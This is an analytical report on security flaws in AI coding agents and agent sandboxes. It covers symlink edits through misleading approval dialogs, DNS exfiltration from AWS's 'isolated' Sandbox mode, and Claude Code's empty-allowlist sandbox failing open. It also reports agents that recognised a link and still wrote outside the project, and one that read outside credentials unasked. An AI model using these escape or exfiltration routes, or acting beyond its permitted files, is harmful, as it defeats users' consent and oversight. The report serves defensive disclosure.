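By May 2026, OpenAI had adopted a compromise for hooks in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex stores a hash of each hook definition the user has reviewed and skips any new or changed hook until the user reviews it. Codex prints a warning at startup but doesn't require an immediate decision, so a developer in a hurry can keep working without approving anything.

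Skipping a hook can also be risky, because some hooks protect the user. One of OpenAI's example hooks stops people from pasting secret keys into a conversation. If a colleague improves that hook, the protection is off until the developer reviews the new version. Codex has an option, whose name begins with `--dangerously-bypass`, to skip the review for automated runs whose hooks have been checked in another way.

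Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined code that can run after a user trusts a project but before they give the agent its first instruction. It found two gaps in Codex's extra review. The review covered a hook's definition but not the contents of the file the hook called. A project's local MCP server got no second review and started automatically once the user had trusted the project.

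Extending the Codex approach to MCP servers would answer most of OpenAI's objection. A changed server would stay off until the developer reviewed it, and the startup warning would appear only when there was something to review. Extending it to the scripts as well would add interruptions, but these programs run with the developer's full access, so the extra prompts seem worth it unless a team changes its scripts daily.

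Claude Code already repeats its trust prompt at every launch when a user starts it directly in their home folder. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the tool saves the answer for any other folder, but in the home folder the answer lasts for one session and no setting turns the prompt off.

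## The file-edit approval that named the wrong file

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another file or folder. When a program edits the link, the operating system changes the file it points to, which can be anywhere on the machine.

On 8 July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described how six coding agents handled a link to a file outside the project. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked the developer to approve an edit to a file that seemed to be in the project, then changed the file outside it. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before offering the developer a choice, and Augment changed it without offering one.

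Wiz sells cloud security products, including one that detects this kind of attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out that Google owns Wiz. Google is also among the vendors Wiz praises for responding well, so there is reason for caution about how Wiz compares them. The technical findings have better support because Amazon and Cursor each published an advisory confirming a flaw.

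### The name in the dialog

Suppose a developer downloads a project and asks Claude Code to set it up. Claude Code proposes a change and shows the prompt "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The developer approves because the name looks like that of a routine file inside the project. In Wiz's test, `project_settings.json` was a link, and the edit went to a file in the developer's home folder.

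Wiz used two main targets across the six products. One was the list of SSH keys, which are digital keys for remote login. Anyone whose key is on the list can log in without a password. The other was the startup file for zsh, a program that runs typed commands. Every line in that file runs whenever the developer opens a terminal.

Approving the edit changed whatever file the link led to, though a reasonable user would take the dialog to mean that only the named file would change. The dialog therefore lacked Consent Integrity, the property that the action that runs is the one shown for approval.

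An attentive developer might still have noticed something odd. Cursor, for example, showed the proposed change itself, and a login key looks out of place in a settings file. But text that does nothing in a settings file can be a working command in a startup file, so a developer who checks the text against the wrong file name may reasonably conclude that it is harmless.

The tools could have found the real destination by resolving the path, which means following any links until they reach the actual file. Wiz notes that attackers have for decades exploited programs that skip this step, including package installers and software that runs programs in isolated containers.

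### What the model had already recognised

In Claude Code, the model had identified the link's target before the dialog appeared. Wiz quotes its reasoning: "I can see that project_settings.json is actually a zsh configuration file". The dialog still showed only the link's name.

Wiz also attributes the quoted sentence to Augment's agent, and elsewhere says that Claude Code's reasoning described a link to Claude's own settings file. Wiz may have run several tests or misplaced a quotation. In both versions, the model in Claude Code recognised the link, and Wiz published a screenshot of the reasoning beside the dialog.

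Wiz says that in "several cases" the model had identified the real target but the approval dialog left it out. Claude Code is the only product for which Wiz documents both. Amazon Q's agent recognised the link, but no dialog appeared before it wrote the file. Augment's agent mentioned the real target in the chat and then made the change without asking. For Cursor and Antigravity, Wiz reports a misleading dialog but doesn't say what the model had recognised.

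The mismatch probably arose because the model writes the reasoning, while ordinary program code builds the dialog from the file name in the model's request. If so, nobody chose to hide the target, but the program had no step for passing what the model had found to the dialog.

Copying the model's remarks into the dialog would be an unreliable fix. A model can miss a link, and hostile text in a project might cause it to describe the target as harmless. Amazon Q and Augment also show that a model can identify a link and still write through it. Resolving the path takes no judgement, because the operating system can report where the link leads.

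### Accept and Reject buttons after the write

Windsurf, a code editor made by Cognition, wrote the agent's changes to disk before it showed the Accept and Reject buttons. The buttons only determined whether the changes were kept, although a user would normally expect the file to stay unchanged until they pressed Accept.

Suppose the agent adds a stranger's login key at 10:00 and the developer presses Reject at 10:02. The stranger could have logged in during those two minutes. Removing the key would not recover any files the stranger had copied or remove any program they had installed. Reject is therefore an undo control that at best restores the file's earlier contents, and Wiz doesn't report whether it did even that for a file outside the project.

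Writing first can make sense for ordinary code, because the developer can try the new version immediately and go back if it fails. But some development tools restart a program whenever a file changes, so even an edit inside the project may take effect before the developer has read it. Labelling the buttons "Keep" and "Undo" would at least describe the choice correctly.

Amazon Q also wrote to the file before the user could respond, but it accurately labeled its button "Undo". Better wording alone could not let the user prevent the write.

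Augment showed neither an approval dialog nor an undo button. It also read files through links without asking. When Wiz asked about keys in a project, Augment followed a link to a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and reported in the chat that the project contained a key. A developer could tell from the answer that Augment had read a credential, but not that the file was outside the project.

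### The six products and their fixes

Wiz reported its findings to the vendors between 12 February and 5 March 2026. The table gives each vendor's latest known position. For Augment and Windsurf, that position dates from July, when SecurityWeek also reported that neither had released a fix.

| Product | What the user saw in Wiz's test | Vendor's response | Fix and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | Accepted the flaw as CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0 |
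| Claude Code | The link's name | Rejected the report, then said a warning already existed | Warning in 2.1.32, according to Anthropic; Wiz confirms one in 2.1.173 and later |
| Augment | No dialog | Acknowledged the report on 24 February | None announced by July |
| Cursor | The link's name | Accepted a flaw as CVE-2026-50549 | 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | The link's name | Accepted the flaw; still considering a CVE number in July | Fixed on 22 May; version number unclear |
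| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report on 23 June | None announced by July |

The Amazon Web Services bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers two flaws, and only CVE-2026-12958 concerns links. CVE-2026-12957 allowed a project's configuration to run commands after the user had trusted the folder. Amazon fixed it earlier, in version 1.65.0, so a team that stopped updating at that version would still have the link flaw.

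Those numbers refer to the language server, a background program included in Amazon's plugins. Developers are more likely to see the plugin's own version number. The fixed plugin versions are 2.20 for VS Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors, 2.7.4 for Eclipse and 1.94.0.0 for Visual Studio. Amazon says the language server updates itself unless a network setting prevents it, and that reloading the editor triggers the update.

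AWS describes the link flaw as a missing check on where a link leads. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. Neither entry mentions the Undo button, so Amazon Q may still edit ordinary project files before the user responds, even if Amazon has blocked writes outside the project.

Accounts differ on what went wrong in Cursor. Wiz describes a developer who sees the link's name and clicks Accept. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), Cursor tried to resolve the path before writing. If that failed, it used the original path, treated the file as part of the project and made the change without asking for approval.

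These could be two routes to the same result, or Cursor may have found the second while investigating Wiz's report. Both accounts give 3.0 as the fixed version. But the record doesn't mention Cursor's dialog, so it doesn't confirm that the dialog now shows the resolved path.

NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 9.3 for Cursor's flaw. GitHub supplied the score, and the database's staff had not yet made their own assessment. Wiz dates the CVE to 5 June, while the official record gives 25 June as its publication date.

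Wiz's table gives only one version number for Antigravity, 1.19.6. This is probably the version Wiz tested rather than the fixed release, because Wiz also gives a single number for Claude Code, Augment and Windsurf, none of which it lists as fixed. The date of Google's fix, 22 May, is a safer guide to whether a copy of Antigravity includes it.

Wiz classifies the display failure as CWE-451, but the Cursor record lists only link following, under CWE-59. Engineers can tell from that label to look for the faulty path check, but not that a user may have approved the wrong file.

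ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws outside research.

### Anthropic's threat-model reply

Wiz sent its report on Claude Code to Anthropic on 14 February. Anthropic replied the next day that the case "falls outside our current threat model" and closed the report as "Informative". It reasoned that the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit.

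The first half of this argument relies on the same view of folder trust as Anthropic's reply to Utevsky. The second half treats approving the edit dialog as consent to whatever edit followed, even if the dialog named a different file.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for leaving hostile projects out of its threat model. Once a user trusts such a project, it can run its own hooks without involving the model, and correcting the edit dialog would not prevent this.

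Wiz answers that people can't give informed consent to an edit if the dialog names the wrong file, and calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz doesn't claim to have settled who should detect a deceptive project, but it has the stronger argument about the dialog. Trusting the folder doesn't settle everything, because Claude Code still asks about individual edits so that a developer who trusts a project can refuse a particular change.

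The link might also have entered the project after the developer accepted the trust prompt. The edit dialog would then be the developer's best chance to notice it, provided the dialog named the right file.

Anthropic has accepted responsibility for other problems with links. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* covers a flaw in which Claude Code failed to account for links when it checked the user's deny rules. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* reproduces an advisory about a link that allowed a write outside the workspace despite the sandbox. Anthropic seems to count a link as a vulnerability if it defeats a technical limit, but not if it misleads the person who approves the action.

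Anthropic's release notes make that distinction harder to defend. Its *Changelog* (2026) includes a fix, made soon after version 2.1.68, for a prompt that offered to allow reading from a folder but didn't show the command attached to the request. A user who accepted that prompt had given the same kind of formal consent, but Anthropic still corrected the display.

Wiz also relies on the other vendors' decisions, but it overstates them. It says that "the majority" treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, when only three of the six did. Those three are a majority only of the four vendors that had given a substantive answer.

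Amazon's other flaw is a more useful comparison because AWS issued CVE-2026-12957 for it even though the user had to trust the folder first. At least one large vendor therefore accepts that a flaw can count as a vulnerability even if it only works after the user has given approval.

### The warning dated 5 February

Anthropic gave Wiz a second answer on 7 July, the day before publication. It said the edit dialog had included a link warning since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. It also said that the warning came from an internal security review and that an earlier message declining to comment had been an automatic reply.

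Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reported only that Anthropic disputed the finding. SecurityWeek also included Anthropic's claim that its protections predated the report.

Wiz's results are hard to reconcile with that date. Its table lists Claude Code 2.1.42, which Anthropic released on 13 February, eight days after the warning was supposedly added, but the dialog Wiz describes had no warning. The February reply, as Wiz quotes it, doesn't mention one either, although pointing to an existing warning would have been a better answer than appealing to the threat model.

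The release notes for version 2.1.32 also don't mention a link warning, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic evidently leaves some security changes out of its public notes. The notes for version 2.1.53, for example, omit the fix that stopped projects from suppressing the trust dialog, even though Anthropic's advisory places the fix in that version.

Both accounts could be true. According to a later note, Anthropic improved prompts about unsafe paths in version 2.1.49, released on 19 February, so that they gave the reason for the restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context". Claude Code might have checked for links on 5 February but failed to explain the danger in some dialogs until two weeks later. Alternatively, the original warning might have covered only some kinds of link. Neither explanation has been confirmed, and repeating Wiz's test on versions 2.1.32, 2.1.42 and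 2.1.49 would help to decide between them.

Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files, so 2.1.173 is the safest minimum version for someone who relies on the warning. Anthropic's refusal to treat the report as a vulnerability still makes older versions harder to find, because companies often use CVE numbers to identify outdated software and Wiz's table lists none for this behaviour in Claude Code.

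### Putting the resolved path in the dialog

Wiz recommends that tools resolve links before showing an approval dialog, warn clearly if the real file is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. In the example above, the dialog could read, "This will edit .zshrc in your home folder, outside this project. project_settings.json is a link to that file." The developer could then refuse without knowing how links work.

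Links also have ordinary uses, such as sharing one configuration file among several projects. A strong warning for every link would add to approval fatigue. A tool could limit the interruptions by always showing the resolved path but warning only when the file is outside the project. Teams that keep shared files elsewhere would still see the warning often.

The Cursor record shows why tools also need a safe response when they can't resolve a path. Cursor had the right check but still used the unverified name when the check failed. A safer tool would refuse the edit or tell the user that it couldn't determine the destination.

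A warning can also depend on which file is about to change. *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that Claude Code began asking for confirmation in version 2.1.160 before writing to shell startup files. This protects one of the targets Wiz used, if the tool checks the resolved path. It doesn't protect sensitive files that Anthropic hasn't included.

Claude Code's auto mode lets edits inside the project through without review, so better dialogs don't help there. The tool must correctly determine which files are inside the project. In a similar mode, which accepts edits automatically, a linked folder could let the agent create a file outside the permitted area. Anthropic fixed this flaw soon after version 2.1.68.

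Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has offered a setting that makes Claude Code's editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders, whatever the permission mode. For a developer who never needs to edit files elsewhere, this protects better than another warning because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a file name. The release note doesn't describe how the setting handles links, so a cautious team should test that before relying on it.

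The setting covers the built-in editing tools, but an agent can also change files with shell commands. Adversa AI, Utevsky's employer, showed that agents from six companies could prompt a developer to approve what looked like a harmless copy of a video file while the system wrote to a different location.

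## Amazon's network mode described as complete isolation

A developer may see an edit dialog dozens of times a day but sets the network mode of Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter once, when creating the tool, and may never look at it again.

The Code Interpreter is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that runs code written by AI agents. If someone uploads a spreadsheet to a company's chatbot and asks for average sales by region, the model writes a short program, and the Code Interpreter runs it on a small virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. AWS acknowledges in *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* that such code "can lead to data compromise or security risks". For instance, hostile text in the spreadsheet could cause the model to write a program that looks for secrets.

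The network mode determines where that program could send them. Public mode allows access to the whole internet. VPC mode connects the machine to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls within AWS. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* quotes AWS's original description of Sandbox mode as giving "complete isolation with no external network access".

Code in Sandbox mode could communicate with outside servers through DNS, the internet's system for looking up names. It could also reach S3, Amazon's online storage service. A reasonable customer would conclude from Amazon's description that the code couldn't communicate with any outside server.

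### Why a machine that can look up names is not cut off

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to connect. A program sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't already have the address, it forwards the name to a name server run by or for the domain's owner, then returns the reply to the program.

If a firewall blocks every connection from a machine to example.com but the machine can still use a DNS resolver, a program on the machine can't open the website. Its DNS queries still reach example.com's name server, though, and the answers come back. Anyone can register a domain and run its name server, so the program and an outsider can exchange information through these queries and answers without connecting directly.

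AWS had warned customers about this risk years earlier, in *How to Get Started with Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall* (2021). It said that its ordinary network filters "do not block outbound DNS requests" to its resolver, and that an intruder could use such requests to take data out of a private network. AWS was launching DNS Firewall, which limits the names that machines can look up. Customers had asked for this kind of finer control, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall* (2021).

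A vendor that promises isolation must therefore block ordinary connections, block or restrict DNS lookups, and examine every service the machine can still reach, because outsiders may use those services too. The same applies to other switches described as turning off the internet, such as Codex's empty allow-list.

S3 is a shared service of this kind, since any AWS customer can store files there. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, a cloud practitioner's test of the network modes, Gebala (2026) points out that code in Sandbox mode could in theory copy data to an attacker's storage if the customer had given it broad enough permissions, though he did not try it. Sandbox mode leaves S3 open, so customers must rely on tight permissions to prevent this.

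AWS did not hide the S3 access. Sonrai Security notes that AWS's own documentation showed a sandboxed interpreter using S3, and that the promise excluded only "external" access. If "external" means outside AWS, the S3 access fits that promise, though hardly the claim of "complete isolation". The lookups contradict both claims because they reached servers outside AWS.

Sonrai's main finding was a different weakness that let someone allowed to run code in Sandbox mode read the temporary keys to the interpreter's permissions and use them from another machine. AWS replied that this was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting permissions, but it added a documentation page on the subject. Network isolation does little to prevent this, because the interpreter returns the keys in its normal output.

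### From the first report to the April fix

Two security companies separately found that Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a first test in which a program in Sandbox mode tried to contact an outside server. The connection failed, as documented, but the server still logged the DNS lookup.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, noticed that the virtual machine held an address for sending log files to S3, so it had to be able to look up at least some domain names. The researchers successfully looked up an AWS name, then Google's, then a domain they controlled. Palo Alto Networks and BeyondTrust both sell security products, but AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's result, so the technical finding is not in doubt.

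BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS then asked for a fuller demonstration with messages passing in both directions, which BeyondTrust supplied on 20 October. By Gebala's account, AWS had moved AgentCore from preview to general availability on 13 October, so new customers were choosing Sandbox mode while AWS knew that lookups could get out of the sandbox.

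AWS released a fix on 1 November. By 17 November it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and told BeyondTrust that it was working on a more robust one. Unit 42 submitted its own report that day. On 23 December AWS told BeyondTrust that it would change the description of Sandbox mode instead of fixing the behaviour. A week later it gave the researcher a $100 gift card and rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10.

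BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and Unit 42 followed on 7 April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported in March that AWS regarded the behaviour as intended and had issued no patch. AWS said in a public statement, which BeyondTrust reproduces, that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups so that S3 would work. AWS closed the channel on 15 April, and BeyondTrust says that data can no longer leave by DNS.

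AWS's explanation covers only part of what Sandbox mode allowed. A program that uses S3 has to look up S3's name, but not every name on the internet. On 26 April Gebala found that code in Sandbox mode could still connect to S3 but could no longer look up google.com or github.com, so AWS had managed to block those lookups without cutting off S3. This may have been harder than it sounds, since AWS had to withdraw its first attempt, and the "other factors" remain unexplained. Still, AWS released a fix and assigned a severity score of 7.5, so at some point it treated the behaviour as a defect.

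Gebala dates the fix differently from BeyondTrust, writing that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on 7 April. A test on 26 April can't show that, and BeyondTrust's date is more specific. Gebala also suggests that Unit 42 may have described Public mode under an older label. This is unlikely, because Public mode allows direct connections, and Unit 42 and BeyondTrust both found them blocked.

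### The old and new wording

AWS has described Sandbox mode in at least three ways. The right-hand column shows what the researchers found the mode allowed at the time.

| Period | AWS's wording | What code could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "complete isolation with no external network access" | Look up any name; connect to S3 |
| Before the April fix | "can access Amazon S3 for data operations and perform DNS resolution" | Look up any name; connect to S3 |
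| May 2026 | "limited external network access to AWS services" | Look up AWS names; connect to S3 |

The middle version, which Unit 42 quotes, was accurate but easy to misread. "Perform DNS resolution" sounds routine, and a developer who doesn't work in security could miss that it meant data could leave. AWS explains the danger plainly in *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic*, which lists preventing this kind of data theft as a primary use of the product. AWS could have told AgentCore customers the same thing with a sentence such as "Code in this mode can send data to outside servers through name lookups."

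The May 2026 text, from AWS's *Resource management*, names S3 and no longer mentions DNS, which matches Gebala's results for the repaired mode. The set-up instructions give less detail. AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter*, as it stood in July 2026, describes Sandbox as an "Environment with limited external network access" without specifying the limit. It also offers only Sandbox and Public, so customers who need complete isolation have to find VPC mode, which AWS recommends for them, on a separate page.

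### Lookups in VPC mode

Gebala ran the same program in every mode on 26 April 2026, using his own AWS account in the Frankfurt region. The work took about six hours and cost about eight cents. For VPC mode he built a private network with no route to the internet, then tested it with and without DNS Firewall.

| Network mode | Names the code could look up | Direct connections |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Any | Anywhere |
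| Sandbox | AWS names | S3 only |
| VPC without DNS Firewall | Any | Only within the private network |
| VPC with DNS Firewall | AWS names | Only within the private network |

As the third row shows, VPC mode without DNS Firewall restricted lookups less in late April than the repaired Sandbox mode did. AWS told BeyondTrust that VPC mode provides "complete network isolation", but a customer who switched to it without adding DNS Firewall would have kept the weakness they were trying to avoid.

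Gebala tested only one region on one day, and he did not run his own name server to confirm that a message would arrive. He also maintains a tool for auditing AWS accounts and offers consulting on the subject. But his result is what one would expect from AWS's general documentation. AWS explains on its security blog that lookups from a private network take a separate path from other internet traffic and bypass other network security controls.

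AWS's advice on VPC mode has been inconsistent. Its public statement said VPC customers get "complete control over DNS resolution", which is true if they use it, and it told Unit 42 that DNS Firewall could stop data leaving through DNS. But *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, as it stood in June 2026, does not include this advice and states that connected tools can by default "communicate only with resources inside the same VPC". Unless AWS has changed the default since Gebala's test, a customer who relied on that sentence would make the same mistake as those who relied on the old description of Sandbox mode.

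An automated AWS compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, has the same gap. It fails any custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode, but it tests only the network mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode passes whether or not DNS Firewall is on.

### Whether changing the description was enough

AWS was right to correct the description but should have done so sooner. It reproduced the problem on 4 September 2025 but did not tell BeyondTrust until 23 December that it would rewrite the description. Even a vendor that expects to release a fix within weeks can correct a false sentence in the meantime.

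An accurate description can be an adequate remedy for new customers if they understand it and have a safer option. The rewritten text only partly met those conditions. Customers who knew what DNS resolution implied could choose VPC mode and add DNS Firewall, but others would probably choose the mode called Sandbox, whose description mentioned access to one storage service and a technical term they didn't understand.

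AWS's rewrite of the page hardly helped customers who had already chosen Sandbox mode. A company might have created an interpreter in November 2025 to analyse its clients' spreadsheets, read "complete isolation", and allowed the interpreter to read all the company's stored files because it believed nothing could get out. After the rewrite, the interpreter would have kept the same mode and permissions, and its lookups would still have reached the whole internet. The company would have learned of the change only from the press or by rereading a page it had no reason to open. The accounts by BeyondTrust and Unit 42 mention no notice from AWS to existing customers.

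The permissions in this example are realistic. Unit 42 says that customers often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful permissions that they would never have given to one in Public mode, though it offers no figures. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 file in the account and had full access to the customer's stored passwords and keys and to its databases in one AWS service. The false description therefore did harm beyond the lookups by giving customers a reason to allow the code more access.

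Even a company that heard the news had a good deal of work to do. According to AWS's template reference, changing an interpreter's network mode means replacing the interpreter. VPC mode then needs a private network with its own access rules, and Gebala's attempts to run code there timed out until he corrected one of those rules. Finding every affected interpreter could also be difficult, since Amazon's built-in one doesn't appear in the list that audit scripts use. The company couldn't easily check what had happened earlier either, because, as Sonrai points out, AWS logs the code sent to an interpreter only if the customer turns that logging on.

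AWS's April fix changed the enforcement layer, so it protected every customer in Sandbox mode without requiring them to read anything. This was the right remedy for the lookups from the start, because hardly anyone could have needed them. Finding an outside server's address is no use for ordinary work if the program can't connect to that server.

For S3, correcting the description of the mode was better than blocking access. BeyondTrust reports that access to S3 from Sandbox mode was a key customer requirement, so blocking it would have broken the uses that people chose the mode for. Those customers needed to know about the access so they could limit the interpreter's permissions to the files it had to use.

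AWS also can't correct other people's copies of its old promise. Tutorials Dojo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Cheat Sheet* (2025), a study guide last updated in December 2025, still said in September 2026 that code runs with "no external network access". In November 2026, Alchemy's *AWS.BedrockAgentCore reference*, the manual for a tool that developers use to set up AWS services, still labelled the sandboxed interpreter "no network egress", meaning that nothing can leave over the network. That is wrong even after the April fix, because code in Sandbox mode can still send files to S3. BeyondTrust's own article, by contrast, still includes the March advice that AWS had decided not to make a fix, although its opening announces one.

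## Internet-off settings in Claude Code and Codex

Amazon's Sandbox mode blocked direct connections but still allowed DNS lookups. The strictest network setting in Claude Code's sandbox blocked nothing in autumn 2025.

### An empty list that allowed everything

Claude Code's sandbox is built on sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic also publishes separately for use in other agents. Anthropic wrote in the library's documentation that an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (May 2026), the sandbox instead treated an empty list as "allow everything".

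The flaw, CVE-2025-66479, arose because the software used one test, whether the list had any entries, to make two decisions. If the list had at least one entry, the software started a proxy to check each request against the list, and it restricted the network so that commands couldn't bypass the proxy. If the list was empty, it did neither. The proxy wasn't needed, because it had nothing to let through, but without the restriction, commands could connect directly to the internet.

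| List of allowed domains | Expected result | Actual result before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No restriction | No restriction |
| Empty | No access | No restriction |
| One entry | Access to that domain only | Access to that domain only |
| Several entries | Access to those domains only | Access to those domains only |

The software also replaced a missing list with an empty one before counting, so it couldn't distinguish a developer who had set no limit from one who had asked for the tightest possible limit.

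Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16 of the library by separating the two decisions. The library now turns on the restriction whenever any network settings are present, and it starts the proxy only if the list has entries.

An empty list means different things in different products. Blaxel, which also offers sandboxes for running code, has a setting with the same name, `allowedDomains`. According to its documentation, an empty list allows every domain the user hasn't forbidden. A developer who copied an empty list from one product to the other would get the opposite result, even if both worked as documented. E2B, another sandbox provider, avoids this confusion for one of its network lists by explaining separately what happens if the user omits the list, fills it in or leaves it empty.

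### What Anthropic told Claude Code users

Anthropic released the sandbox in Claude Code on 20 October 2025 and the fix in version 2.0.55 on 26 November. Anyone who used an empty list in those five weeks had no network protection.

The release notes for 2.0.55 have four entries, and none mentions the sandbox. Three concern keyboard navigation, multiple-choice questions and file search. In the fourth, Anthropic reports that it had stopped forcing a proxy to look up domain names by default. That setting is separate from the sandbox fix, and Anthropic was still adjusting it in November 2026.

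Anthropic had been more open two months earlier. Its September 2025 release notes for versions 1.0.120 and 1.0.124 each included an entry that began "Fixed security vulnerability" and named the permission checks involved.

Aonan Guan, a security researcher who later found another flaw in the same sandbox, complained to SecurityWeek that teams had received "no notice afterwards that it had ever been off". He also objected that Anthropic had assigned the CVE to a library that most Claude Code users don't know exists.

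The official advisory largely supports him. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces it under the library's name, dated 4 December, eight days after the Claude Code update. The advisory mentions only `sandbox-runtime`, so a company that searched for known flaws in Claude Code would probably have missed it. Anthropic had good reason to name the library, because the library contained the error and other products might use it, but Anthropic could also have published a second notice for Claude Code.

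The advisory is also vague about who was affected. CIRCL's copy, *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), describes a sandbox that failed if its policy "did not configure any allowed domains". The people with most to lose had left that list empty on purpose, but a reader could easily take the wording to mean that careless users had forgotten to fill it in.

Guan goes too far in claiming that teams had no way to know. The library's code is public, and CIRCL's copy credits another developer, bendrucker, with reporting the problem. A team could also have tried to open a website from inside the sandbox, though few people test a switch they have just set to "off".

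INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at only 1.8 out of 10. The detailed rating in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) assumes that an attacker already has high privileges on the machine and that little confidential information would leak. The low score is partly reasonable because the flaw only removed a barrier, and an attacker would still have needed to get harmful code running. But the assumptions fit a coding agent badly, because someone with no privileges can influence the agent through hostile text in a downloaded file, and a sandboxed command can read most of the computer. AWS scored the name lookups in its own sandbox at 7.5, although they were a much narrower opening.

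The flaw Guan himself reported affected lists that did have entries. Until spring 2026, a program could get past the filter by disguising a forbidden address as a permitted one. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found this flaw itself and released the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version, so 2.1.90 and later are safe from this flaw by both accounts. He says Anthropic assigned no CVE and left this fix out of its release notes too.

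### Settings that fail open

A control fails open if an error or an unexpected value leaves access unrestricted, and fails closed if the same problem blocks access. The empty list failed open. This kind of failure is hard to notice because everything seems to work, and here developers' installations and tests ran without trouble. If the sandbox had wrongly blocked every download, they would have complained within hours.

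Claude Code is also designed to run commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as it stood in May 2026, the tool shows a warning when this happens. On a build server, there may be nobody to read that warning. The sandbox can fail to start even on an ordinary computer. On Linux, the user must install two extra packages for it to work. On Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, the default security policy from version 24.04 onward also blocks a feature the sandbox needs until the user adds an exception.

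Anthropic intends the stricter setting, `failIfUnavailable`, for organisations that require the sandbox as a security measure. The default is convenient for people who use the sandbox mainly to see fewer permission prompts, since a missing package doesn't stop their work. For someone who turned the sandbox on to keep a client's data from leaving the machine, stopping is the better default.

A bug also let the agent's retries outside the sandbox skip the permission prompt. Anthropic's release notes for 17 April 2026 include a fix. Since 30 October 2025, users have been able to turn off these retries completely. Those who had done so should have been safe from the bug, because Claude Code then ignores requests to leave the sandbox.

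Even with the empty list fixed, the setting doesn't fully block internet access in Claude Code, because the user can still approve a new domain when prompted. An administrator can set `allowManagedDomainsOnly` to make Claude Code refuse such requests automatically. The agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so a developer who wants the whole session offline has to restrict that tool too.

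### What "off" covers in Codex cloud

In Codex cloud, the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, users set internet access separately for each environment, which is a saved configuration for coding tasks. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation stated that the "Off" setting "completely blocks internet access," but the same page opened with an exception for setup scripts, which keep full internet access.

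| Part of the task | Off | On, with an allow-list | On, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup scripts | Any address | Any address | Any address |
| The agent's work after setup | No internet | Listed domains | Any address |

Suppose a developer leaves internet access off and asks Codex to fix a billing program. The setup script first downloads the packages the program needs. Codex then cuts the connection, and the agent edits the code and runs the tests offline.

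This arrangement protects against the danger OpenAI illustrates at greatest length, in which hidden instructions in a web page or bug report cause the agent to send code to a stranger. The instructions can't affect the model during setup because it isn't yet in control, and it has no internet access once it is.

The switch offers less protection against harmful packages. Installing a package often means running its author's code, which can connect to any address during setup. If one of the billing program's packages contained malware, it could send out anything the setup stage can read before the agent starts. Blocking the internet during setup would prevent this, but many projects couldn't install what they need. OpenAI's division between setup and the agent's work is sensible, but the word "completely" overstates the protection.

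The documentation page is titled "Agent internet access", so a careful reader could take "Off" to apply only to the agent. The settings screen is less clear. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) includes a screenshot of it, published the day the feature launched in June 2025. With the switch on, the screen showed a warning that internet access could expose code and secrets and referred users to the documentation for an example, but it didn't mention setup scripts.

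That screenshot doesn't show for certain what a user sees with the switch off, and OpenAI may have redesigned the screen since. On this evidence, though, the manual mentioned that setup scripts could still use the internet, but the interface didn't. A user who chose "Off" to keep a confidential project away from the internet would misunderstand the setting. A label such as "Off while the agent works; setup scripts can still use the internet" would correct this without changing how the software works.

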